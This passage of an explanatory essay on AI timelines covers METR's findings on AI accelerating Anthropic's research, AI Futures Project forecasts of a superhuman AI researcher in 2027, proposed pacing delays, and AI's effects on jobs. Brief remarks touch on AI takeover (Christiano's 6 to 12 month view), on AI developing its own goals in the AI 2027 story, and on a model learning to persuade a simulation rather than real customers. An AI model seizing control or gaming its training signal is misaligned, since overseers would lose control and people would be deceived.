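Readers can't settle the matter from the published study, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and contrasts it with the data that OpenAI and Google have released. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

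The full version might not settle the argument either, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers are unsure about it too. For now, the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration rests largely on trust in METR, which takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. The evidence that Anthropic's scores are rising faster is stronger, because METR was able to publish the figures.

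### A test of AI working alone

Researchers can also give AI a research problem to solve alone and compare its results with those of people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried to compare the two by cost, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent cut takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while people might have cut it by 4 per cent for the same money. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

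On small budgets, the better models were cheaper than people. METR calls the budget above which people have the advantage the "expenditure horizon", and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

The models in this test were older than the ones behind Anthropic's latest gains, and they worked alone, whereas Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant. Their modest results are therefore compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic. People could supply the original ideas and have AI carry them out or find faster ways to test them. In the ten-week example, suppose AI makes the staff 1.7 times as productive and also halves the time that experiments take. The staff's part then takes 2.9 weeks and the experiments 2.5, so the project takes 5.4 weeks and overall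 progress is almost 1.6 times as fast. Faster experiments could therefore speed up progress beyond the limit of what faster coding alone can achieve. The contest gives less support to forecasts of fully automated research. Agents at OpenAI still fail at many tasks that would take a researcher less than a day, as the success rates by task length show.

### From AI research to accounting, sales and management

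Even if AI companies automate their own research, an accountant's job would be safe until the automated researchers had built a system that can do accounting. Forecasters argue for this step less often than for the ones before it. The researchers might find a general method that lets a model learn any job from a few weeks of experience, as a new hire does. Patel's forecast relies on this. AI could then take on bookkeeping, sales and management at almost the same time. Or the researchers might have to build practice tasks and ways to grade them for each occupation, which would take longer for some jobs than for others.

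Hanson expects something closer to the second. He writes that schools teaching only mathematics might still produce good candidates for important jobs, because people who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard things well. The same needn't be true of a machine trained on mathematics. A country couldn't get rich by training its people in mathematics and selling mathematical advice, because the world doesn't need that much of it. Hanson thinks an AI industry that made huge gains only in mathematics and coding might likewise have little effect on the rest of the economy for some time.

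He finds little sign so far that AI is improving most other jobs. Even in software, he says, total pay for programmers hasn't noticeably risen, though economists would predict a rise if AI made programmers much more productive. That prediction is open to dispute, since employers might spend less on programmers if each can do more and customers don't want much more software.

The tests of office and freelance work only partly support Hanson. AI has improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, where most projects involve design, video or sound, so progress hasn't been limited to mathematics and code. But nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of that improvement came from general ability and how much from training on similar work, and the best models still fall short of Epoch's standard for employees. METR's finding of doubled progress applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't resolve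 the question.

If the automated researchers had to automate jobs one at a time, accounting would probably be among the earlier ones. Much of the work has a right answer, and a company could generate thousands of fictional sets of books with known errors for a model to practise on. The model would still need examples of how real firms handle unusual contracts, and most of those are in private files.

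Sales is harder to practise because success depends on what a customer does. An AI company could have its model sell to simulated customers, but the model might learn to persuade the simulation rather than real people. Real customers would give better feedback, but more slowly, and many would refuse for reasons unrelated to the seller.

Management gives the slowest feedback of the three. When a manager drops a product or promotes someone, a year may pass before anyone can tell whether the decision was right, and even then other causes may explain the result. Automated researchers could speed up everything that happens on a computer, but they would still have to wait that long for feedback unless they found a way to learn good judgement from far fewer examples.

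## Why do some forecasters say early 2027?

Forecasters who name 2027 are predicting different events. Aschenbrenner expected AI that could do essentially all remote jobs by then. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that AI with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner could arrive in late 2026 or 2027. The *AI 2027* scenario has AI overtaking human programmers in March 2027. In November 2026 a simulation by the same group gave February 2027 for an AI that could take over research at an AI company, but that date covers only AI research, and it isn't the date the group expects.

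### What Anthropic told the White House

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined this as AI that can:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering
- use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including mouse, keyboard, audio and video
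- work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a capable employee would
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The second and third items describe something close to a drop-in remote worker. The first requires far more than most remote jobs do, so AI could take over most remote work and still not meet Anthropic's definition.

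Anthropic's confidence is hard to judge. Its submission said "could emerge as soon as", which someone could write even if they thought the chance was only one in five. But when Anthropic announced the submission on its website, it wrote "we expect" and narrowed the date to late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, who examined the forecast for Redwood Research in the autumn of 2025, took it to mean a probability of about 50 per cent, while his own estimate was 6 per cent.

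Greenblatt also tried to make the forecast testable. He takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all of an AI company's research without human help, and virtually all the remote research at most companies in most scientific fields. It could also automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though Anthropic might have only enough chips to do about a quarter of America's remote white-collar work at once. Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027.

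He then worked backwards from March 2027 to see what should happen before then, assuming no sudden breakthrough. By September 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks inside the company that would take a decent engineer many months. It would automate virtually all research engineering by December and virtually all AI research by February.

Greenblatt set these checkpoints, not Anthropic, but AI seems to have fallen far short of the September one. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Greenblatt's preferred trend, by contrast, was too slow. It implied a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks by the end of 2026, but GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week by November.

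Anthropic's leaders have continued to give similar dates. According to Greenblatt, co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this forecast. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that one of the co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

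*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This milestone is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding. In the story, the automated programmers speed up AI research, and much more capable systems follow within the year.

Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, explained in Astral Codex Ten that 2027 was Kokotajlo's "modal" year, the single year he thought most likely. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 during the writing, but changing the story would have been annoying. Other members of the team had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. The group never said that the story would probably come true on schedule, and Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a four in five chance that reality would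 be slower.

The most likely year for an event can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 22 per cent in 2027, 17 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 39 per cent over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance that the event happens by the end of that year is only 32 per cent, and the median falls in early 2029.

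The rest of the story is less likely than its date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team chose what seemed most likely for the big questions, such as timing and the government's role, then had to invent details they knew were individually improbable. For example, they gave perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story.

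Newspapers later reported that the group had delayed its forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects that several of them compared the old modal year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from 2027 makes the change look a year larger.

### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

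The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. These are the median dates that the AI Futures Project lists for its two main forecasters:

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 | About 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's dates had already changed a great deal before 2022. A forecast he made in 2018 implies a median of roughly 2070. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland moved his partly because the group corrected its forecasting model, and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down ("downlift").

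In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model it had published with the scenario. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from a more cautious assumption about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

Timelines began to shorten in spring 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting, both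 publicly and privately, that automated research would come sooner than the group thought.

The August update changed less, bringing both men's medians for the Automated Coder forward by roughly half a year. Lifland and colleagues also found that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the *AI 2027* story. Kokotajlo used 75 per cent, at which nine months of the story take a year, and got an Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, he got early 2028.

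This comparison assumes that events are following the story, but more slowly, which was only partly true. The chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but the next one, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, had not come true.

### Five quick estimates from November

On 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, the group brought its dates forward sharply. METR's figures imply that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts reality five months *ahead* of the *AI 2027* story on that measure. They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several simple ways:

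| What they extended | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up that comes with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |

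The research-taste estimate assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent, faster pace but that the pace doesn't rise any further. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

The second row exponentially extends employees' own reports, a kind of evidence METR considers very weak. Lifland and colleagues think mid-2028 could be too early if staff overrate the help they get, or too late if the speed-up grows faster than exponentially.

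Each extra point on the index now brings a bigger speed-up than earlier points did. Extending that pattern gives an estimate of December 2027 if staff reports are accurate. If AI was doing almost nothing for research a year ago, the whole speed-up must have happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the estimate is July.

Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, and a SAR would have to come first. But the model predicts this only if there is a software-only singularity, which Erdil thinks is unlikely in the next three years.

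Four of the five estimates fall in 2027, though none gives a date early in the year. The estimates share much of their evidence. Most rely on data from one company, Anthropic, and some on the impressions of its staff. If Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be temporary, several estimates will be wrong.

### Where February 2027 comes from

The February 2027 date comes from the group's full simulation, the AI Futures Model. Nobody knows the right value for many of its inputs, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves, so the forecasters give each input a range and run the simulation many times with different values from those ranges. Each run produces one possible history of AI, with its own date for a SAR.

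For the November update, Lifland and colleagues used the same model and ranges but kept only the runs that matched METR's evidence, in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median date for a SAR among those runs is February 2027.

An invented example shows why the date is so early. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 runs reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November because their inputs happened to include AI that was already good at research and improving quickly. For the same reason, most of those 30 reach a SAR within a few months. The other 970 runs, in which progress was slower, no longer count.

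The kept runs differ from the simple research-taste estimate in two ways. In the median kept run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. The full model also includes further speedups from automation, which the straight-line estimate leaves out.

The date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also limited the runs to those in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. A run that went from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months rose more slowly than one that started from 1.1, so it takes longer to reach a SAR.

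The February 2027 date therefore depends heavily on the figure of 1.7, which is uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace runs from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, its own contribution would be a factor of 1.24 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end. At 1.24, the filter would keep much more ordinary histories, with later dates.

Based on all the evidence, the paper forecasts a SAR at some point in 2027, rather than specifically in February. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They are still much earlier than the forecasts from the summer. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the three forecasters, gave a SAR only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

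### What the forecasters got wrong

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Perhaps METR's estimate is too high, or something unlikely happened. But a miss this large should also reduce confidence in the model.

How much METR's figure should lower confidence in the model depends on how likely such a speed-up would be if the model were wrong. Suppose someone in August was 80 per cent sure that the model was broadly right, and gave the speed-up a 4 per cent chance if it was right and a 30 per cent chance if it was wrong. The joint probabilities are 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.032, for a sound model and 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, for a faulty one. If METR's figure is correct, that person's confidence in the model should fall to 0.032 / 0.092, or about 35 per cent.

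Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's inputs and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. The assumption from December 2025 is an obvious candidate. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would help research before it could do all the coding, and AI now seems to be helping much more than that. That change was a large part of why the dates moved back by three to five years, so reversing it would bring them forward again.

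The miss also weakens the case for February, because that date comes from the extreme runs of a model that has just failed. In those runs, AI speeds up progress largely because it has good research taste. At Anthropic, AI might instead be speeding up progress by writing code and running experiments very quickly, while people still choose nearly all the ideas. If so, the filtered runs would overestimate AI's research taste, and the SAR would come later than February. METR's interviews fit this explanation fairly well, since staff described AI mainly as an assistant.

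Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had itself published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold acceleration about six weeks before METR's report. He thinks people who are now changing their forecasts dramatically should have done so months ago.

### How early 2027 looks in December 2026

Late 2026 has almost passed without powerful AI. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, so it may meet the Nobel standard in that field. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still couldn't do Epoch's office tasks as well as an employee, so they can't do the vast majority of remote jobs. Anthropic has stronger models that it hasn't released, but its researchers use AI mostly as a helper. For Anthropic's forecast to come true by early 2027, AI would have to improve more in a few months than it has in the past year.

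A forecast of a SAR later in 2027 is much easier to defend. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, chips or data over the next 12 months, although Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the study. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, goes further than the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. OpenAI's own target for an AI researcher is March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

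The main evidence against 2027 comes from AI's work inside OpenAI. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that agents there could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. So AI is ahead of the scenario in how much it speeds up research, but behind in how much it can reliably do alone. Both findings could be right, but a company would need reliability as well as speed to dismiss its researchers.

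Politics could also delay the date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off the main training run for its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

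Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran these measures through the group's model. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use any better methods the company has found since November.

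The waiting periods have a larger effect because they hold up the research itself:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to a SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

TED-AI is delayed more than a SAR, presumably because more generations of AI have to come first and each one is delayed. The second row is based on the generous assumption that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. In that case, a TED-AI otherwise due in autumn 2027 would arrive in 2028, and the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 would fall below the group's estimate of 35 to 65 per cent.

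## If AI can do the work, how soon will it replace workers?

Even if AI that can do all white-collar work arrives in 2027, employers could take years to replace workers with it. So far, AI seems to have reduced the hiring of young workers in some occupations but has had little visible effect on total employment.

Tawil sorts the forecasts of what happens next into three groups:

- The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade.
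- The patient expect the change to take several decades, because AI is unreliable and companies are slow to reorganise.
- The excited expect AI to create more work for people than it eliminates.

People who are alarmed and those who are patient disagree about how fast AI will improve and how fast employers will adopt it. People who are excited can accept fast adoption because they expect displaced workers to find other jobs.

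### What employers have to solve first

Employers need AI to be reliable as well as capable, and reliability has improved more slowly than capability. Tawil cites Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier. Checking a financial model can take nearly as long as building it, and one early error may mean redoing the whole thing. AI's mistakes may also be harder to catch than people's.

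Much of what an employee knows also exists only inside the firm. Some of it sits in dozens of old programs that store data in incompatible formats, and some of it isn't written down anywhere. For example, an accountant might know that one branch always reports its rent a month late. A new hire learns these things by getting them wrong and being corrected, but today's models don't learn permanently from a user's corrections.

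An AI agent that closes a firm's books needs access to the firm's payroll and bank accounts, which gives attackers another way to reach them. If the agent gets the books wrong, it may be unclear whether the firm, the AI company or the person who approved them is liable. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules also limit which tasks AI may legally do. For example, the ratings Anthropic used in a study of AI's effects on work class authorising drug refills as a task a language model could speed up, but Anthropic has never seen Claude used for it.

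People who expect replacement to be slow give reorganisation as their main reason. Factories had to change their layout to make full use of electricity, which Tawil says took more than forty years. Computers also took decades to show up in productivity statistics. A modern firm might have to redesign its approval procedures and decide who is responsible for an AI agent's work before it could lay off any accountants.

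### Running costs and checking costs

The cost of running AI is falling so fast that it may soon matter less than the cost of checking its work. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough comparison between AI budgets and what people charge. Its median project cost $200 when a freelancer did it, while July's AI budgets were $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. The table below applies the cost formula from the first section, using Fable 5.2's success rate of 41 per cent and assuming that each attempt uses its whole budget, that a check costs $40 (an invented figure) and that a freelancer redoes the failures.

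| | AI attempt | Check | Redoing failures | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer only | – | – | – | $200 |
| $150 budget, 41% success | $150 | $40 | $117 | $307 |
| $50 budget, 41% success | $50 | $40 | $117 | $207 |
| $150 budget after one 13-fold fall, 41% success | $12 | $40 | $117 | $169 |
| $150 budget after two 13-fold falls, 41% success | $1 | $40 | $117 | $158 |
| $150 budget after one 13-fold fall, 80% success | $12 | $40 | $40 | $92 |

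The first year's fall in price turns a loss into a saving. The second year's fall saves only another $11, while raising the success rate to 80 per cent saves $77.

Actual prices may not fall this fast. Epoch's estimate is for a fixed level of performance on benchmarks, and companies often want the newest model, which can cost more to run than the one it replaces. Chips could also be scarce, so if millions of firms wanted AI accountants at once, AI companies could charge almost as much as human accountants had earned.

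In Greenblatt's account of what "powerful AI" would mean for early 2027, Anthropic might have enough chips to do only about a quarter of America's remote white-collar work. But if the 13-fold fall came entirely from needing less computation per task, then in under seven months the same chips could handle all of that work. A chip shortage might therefore delay the replacement of workers by a year or two, but it is a weak reason to expect a delay of decades.

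### The case for fast adoption

A drop-in remote worker would take over a person's existing post, so firms would avoid much of the reorganisation that slowed the adoption of electricity. They wouldn't need new buildings or machinery, but they would still have to deal with licensing and liability.

Companies that wait may also lose customers to competitors that adopt AI sooner. Tawil describes an experiment in which researchers trained randomly chosen early-stage start-ups in uses for AI. The trained start-ups earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. New law firms and insurers built around AI could undercut older ones without having to dismiss anyone.

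Even once AI can do the work, replacing workers could take several years. A forecaster on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of predictions about American jobs, compares it with the decline of photo processing. Digital cameras had made that work almost obsolete, but employment in it took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015.

A recession might speed up the replacement of workers, because firms with falling sales look harder for ways to cut labour costs. Goldman Sachs gave this warning in October, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026). In the bank's main forecast, AI gradually displaces about 9 per cent of US workers, or 15 million people, over ten years, and many of them move to other jobs.

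How many jobs disappear also depends on whether customers buy more of the work when it gets cheaper. A firm that can get software at half the price may well order more of it, but is unlikely to want more accounting. Optimists cite a study of Finnish firms that adopted automated machinery between 1994 and 2018, which suggests that they increased employment by 23 per cent because they used the machines to make new products. Pessimists point to hand-weavers, whose jobs and wages collapsed after the mechanical loom spread.

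AI seems likely to spread through most remote work in less than the forty years that electricity took, because this work already happens on computers. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites census figures showing that about 25 per cent of US workplaces now use AI in some part of their business. But using AI is a much smaller step than replacing someone with it. As of May 2026, only 15 per cent of workers used AI every day, according to Metaculus.

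### What AI could do and what people use it for

Anthropic's March 2026 study is often cited as evidence that adoption of AI lags far behind its ability. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks, but Claude "covers" only 33 per cent.

The two figures measure different things. A task counts towards the 94 per cent if a language model could help a person do it in half the time, sometimes with extra software. The ratings date from 2023 and don't measure whether AI could do the task alone. The 33 per cent comes from work-related use of Claude, so it leaves out everything that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. It also gives half weight to tasks in which Claude assists a person, so if programmers used Claude as an assistant for every task, their measured coverage would be only about 50 per cent.

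The 61-point gap therefore overstates how much work employers could hand over to AI immediately. But part of the gap does reflect slow adoption, which Anthropic attributes partly to legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks.

Anthropic also looked for job losses by comparing unemployment among the quarter of workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers whose jobs are not exposed at all. It found no clear change in the gap since late 2022. The method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would miss a small effect but not mass layoffs. Layoffs could still come later. If a job needs all its tasks done well, automating most of them may leave the worker in place until AI can do the rest.

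### Fewer jobs for young workers

The strongest evidence of an effect concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It compares occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

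The shortfall comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, rather than from young people leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a government survey. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell by 14 per cent, though the result was barely statistically significant.

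Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and they raise several problems themselves:

- Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.
- The gap shrinks when they account for education, so part of it may reflect a worse market for graduates in general.
- National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

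A longer decline in graduates' prospects may be part of the explanation. Cline and Kaymak's study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, summarised by All4Ed (2026), found that young graduates' job searches have been getting longer for decades.

Higher interest rates are a less convincing explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computing jobs. Neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why the losses are concentrated where AI does tasks for people. AI therefore seems likely to have caused some of the shortfall, but nobody knows how much.

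However, researchers at the University of Maryland and the data company LinkUp analysed 155 million US job postings and found that the share aimed at beginners had risen, according to North Dallas Gazette's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026). Payroll records are better evidence, since an employer can advertise a job without filling it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may lead companies to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

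### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if white-collar employment had followed its path from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes this estimate, published in November by the group RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups say the missing jobs are ones companies never filled, rather than the result of layoffs.

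The 1.5 million figure is the distance from a trend line, and AI is only one possible reason for it. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, in which companies took on more staff than they needed.

The timing suggests that AI didn't start the decline. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old, and the first version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes. Few companies could have replaced anyone with it. AI more plausibly explains why white-collar hiring hasn't recovered since.

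### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count could be too low because it includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, which leaves out teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, since a company that hired too many people may prefer to say AI is making it more efficient. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not AI takes over the work.

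A separate count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, shows how erratic these announcements are. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). AI didn't become less capable between May and October, so the swings probably reflect which large companies announced cuts and what reasons they chose to give.

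Goldman Sachs has also estimated the effect on all jobs, including those that companies never filled. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that, in research from earlier that year, the bank estimated that AI reduces US job growth by about 25,000 a month by replacing workers and adds about 9,000 by making others more productive. The net loss of 16,000 a month amounts to about 0.1 per cent of US jobs in a year. The true loss is probably smaller, because the estimate doesn't fully count hiring to build data centres, according to Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt*. The bank estimated that by December construction jobs connected with data centres were 319,000 above their usual trend, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

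Employers report that AI has had little effect on jobs so far. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries and found that 11 per cent of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 per cent of those not using it, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Only 9 per cent of the firms that made cuts said AI had played an important part, or about one in a hundred of the firms that use AI.

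Small average changes in employment can hide large ones in particular industries. Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed* reports that call-centre employment is below its earlier trend by 39 per cent in the US, 33 per cent in Canada and 27 per cent in Germany. Companies may also have moved some of this work to cheaper countries, so AI may not account for the whole shortfall.

### Employment forecasts for 2030 and 2035

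On 5 December 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expected US employment to be slightly lower in 2030 and 2035 than in 2025. The table gives their median forecasts for the change since 2025. The forecasters see a 50 per cent chance that the result falls within the range in brackets and a 25 per cent chance that it falls below it.

| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| All US employment | −0.9% (−6.2 to +3.2) | −2.2% (−11.3 to +4.5) |
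| All US employment if AI stops improving | +0.9% (−3.4 to +4.9) | +0.7% (−5.2 to +6.0) |
| Software developers | −6.7% (−21.9 to +5.3) | −10.4% (−31.8 to +4.9) |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% (−14.3 to +4.1) | −9.7% (−26.8 to +3.6) |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% (+0.3 to +17.9) | +11.8% (+1.4 to +28.7) |

Forecasters expect AI to reduce employment by more than the 2.2 per cent fall suggests, because employment would normally grow. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3 per cent over a decade, so the median forecast for 2035 is about five percentage points below that path. Comparing the first two rows gives a smaller effect of about three points. The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly expects net losses of less than 2 to 4 per cent over the next five years.

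Many people could change jobs even if these forecasts are right. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, that 6 to 16 million US workers may need to find a new occupation within a decade. They still think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

Even if AI could do all remote work by the end of 2027, the Metaculus medians for employment could still be right if most of the workers it replaced found other jobs. Suppose remote jobs disappeared as fast as photo-processing jobs did, with half gone in five years. About 34 per cent of remote jobs would then be gone by the end of 2030. Remote jobs make up at most 37 per cent of US jobs, by Dingel and Neiman's count, so this would be up to 13 per cent of all employment, or about 21 million people. About four in five of them would need to have found other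 work for employment to match the 2030 median. If AI could do the work only from the end of 2030, about 18 per cent of all US jobs would be gone by the end of 2035, and a little over 70 per cent of those workers would need new jobs for employment to match the 2035 median.

That many people could find new jobs, but they would have to do so very quickly. In the early case, more people would lose their jobs in three years than Goldman Sachs expects in ten. The bank also found that workers displaced by past automation had more trouble finding new jobs than other people who lost work.

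The forecasts for software developers are harder to reconcile with early dates, because employment of developers falls even when they move to other occupations, such as nursing. The AI Futures Project's medians for the Automated Coder fall between November 2027 and January 2030. If developers' jobs then followed the photo-processing pattern, at least half would be gone by early 2035. But Metaculus forecasters give less than a one in four chance that employment of developers will fall by even a third.

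Some of them probably doubt that AI will be able to do the work so soon. Others may expect companies to want much more software, or to keep developers to direct the AI and check its output, which the definition of the Automated Coder allows.

The forecasters also disagree considerably, which the medians don't show. Between 42 and 61 people contributed to the forecasts for total employment, and one of the professionals among them expects mass unemployment by 2035. The group gives a one in four chance that employment will fall by more than 11.3 per cent by then. A fall that large would fit early capability dates and fast adoption much better than the median forecast does.

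## How much larger would the economy be if remote work were automated?

Matthew Barnett's 2025 calculation for Epoch AI is the most direct estimate of how much more an economy could produce if AI did its remote work. It starts from the finding that about 34 per cent of US work tasks are remote. Automating those tasks roughly doubles the US economy in Barnett's cautious case, and expands it more than tenfold in the case Barnett thinks more likely. The two cases differ only in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another.

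### Farming and textiles

In many pre-industrial societies, farming produced most of the economy's output. Machines then made it far more productive, but people wanted only a limited amount of extra food, so they spent most of the extra income on other things. Farming now accounts for 1 to 2 per cent of US output, so further improvements in farm machinery can do little for the economy as a whole.

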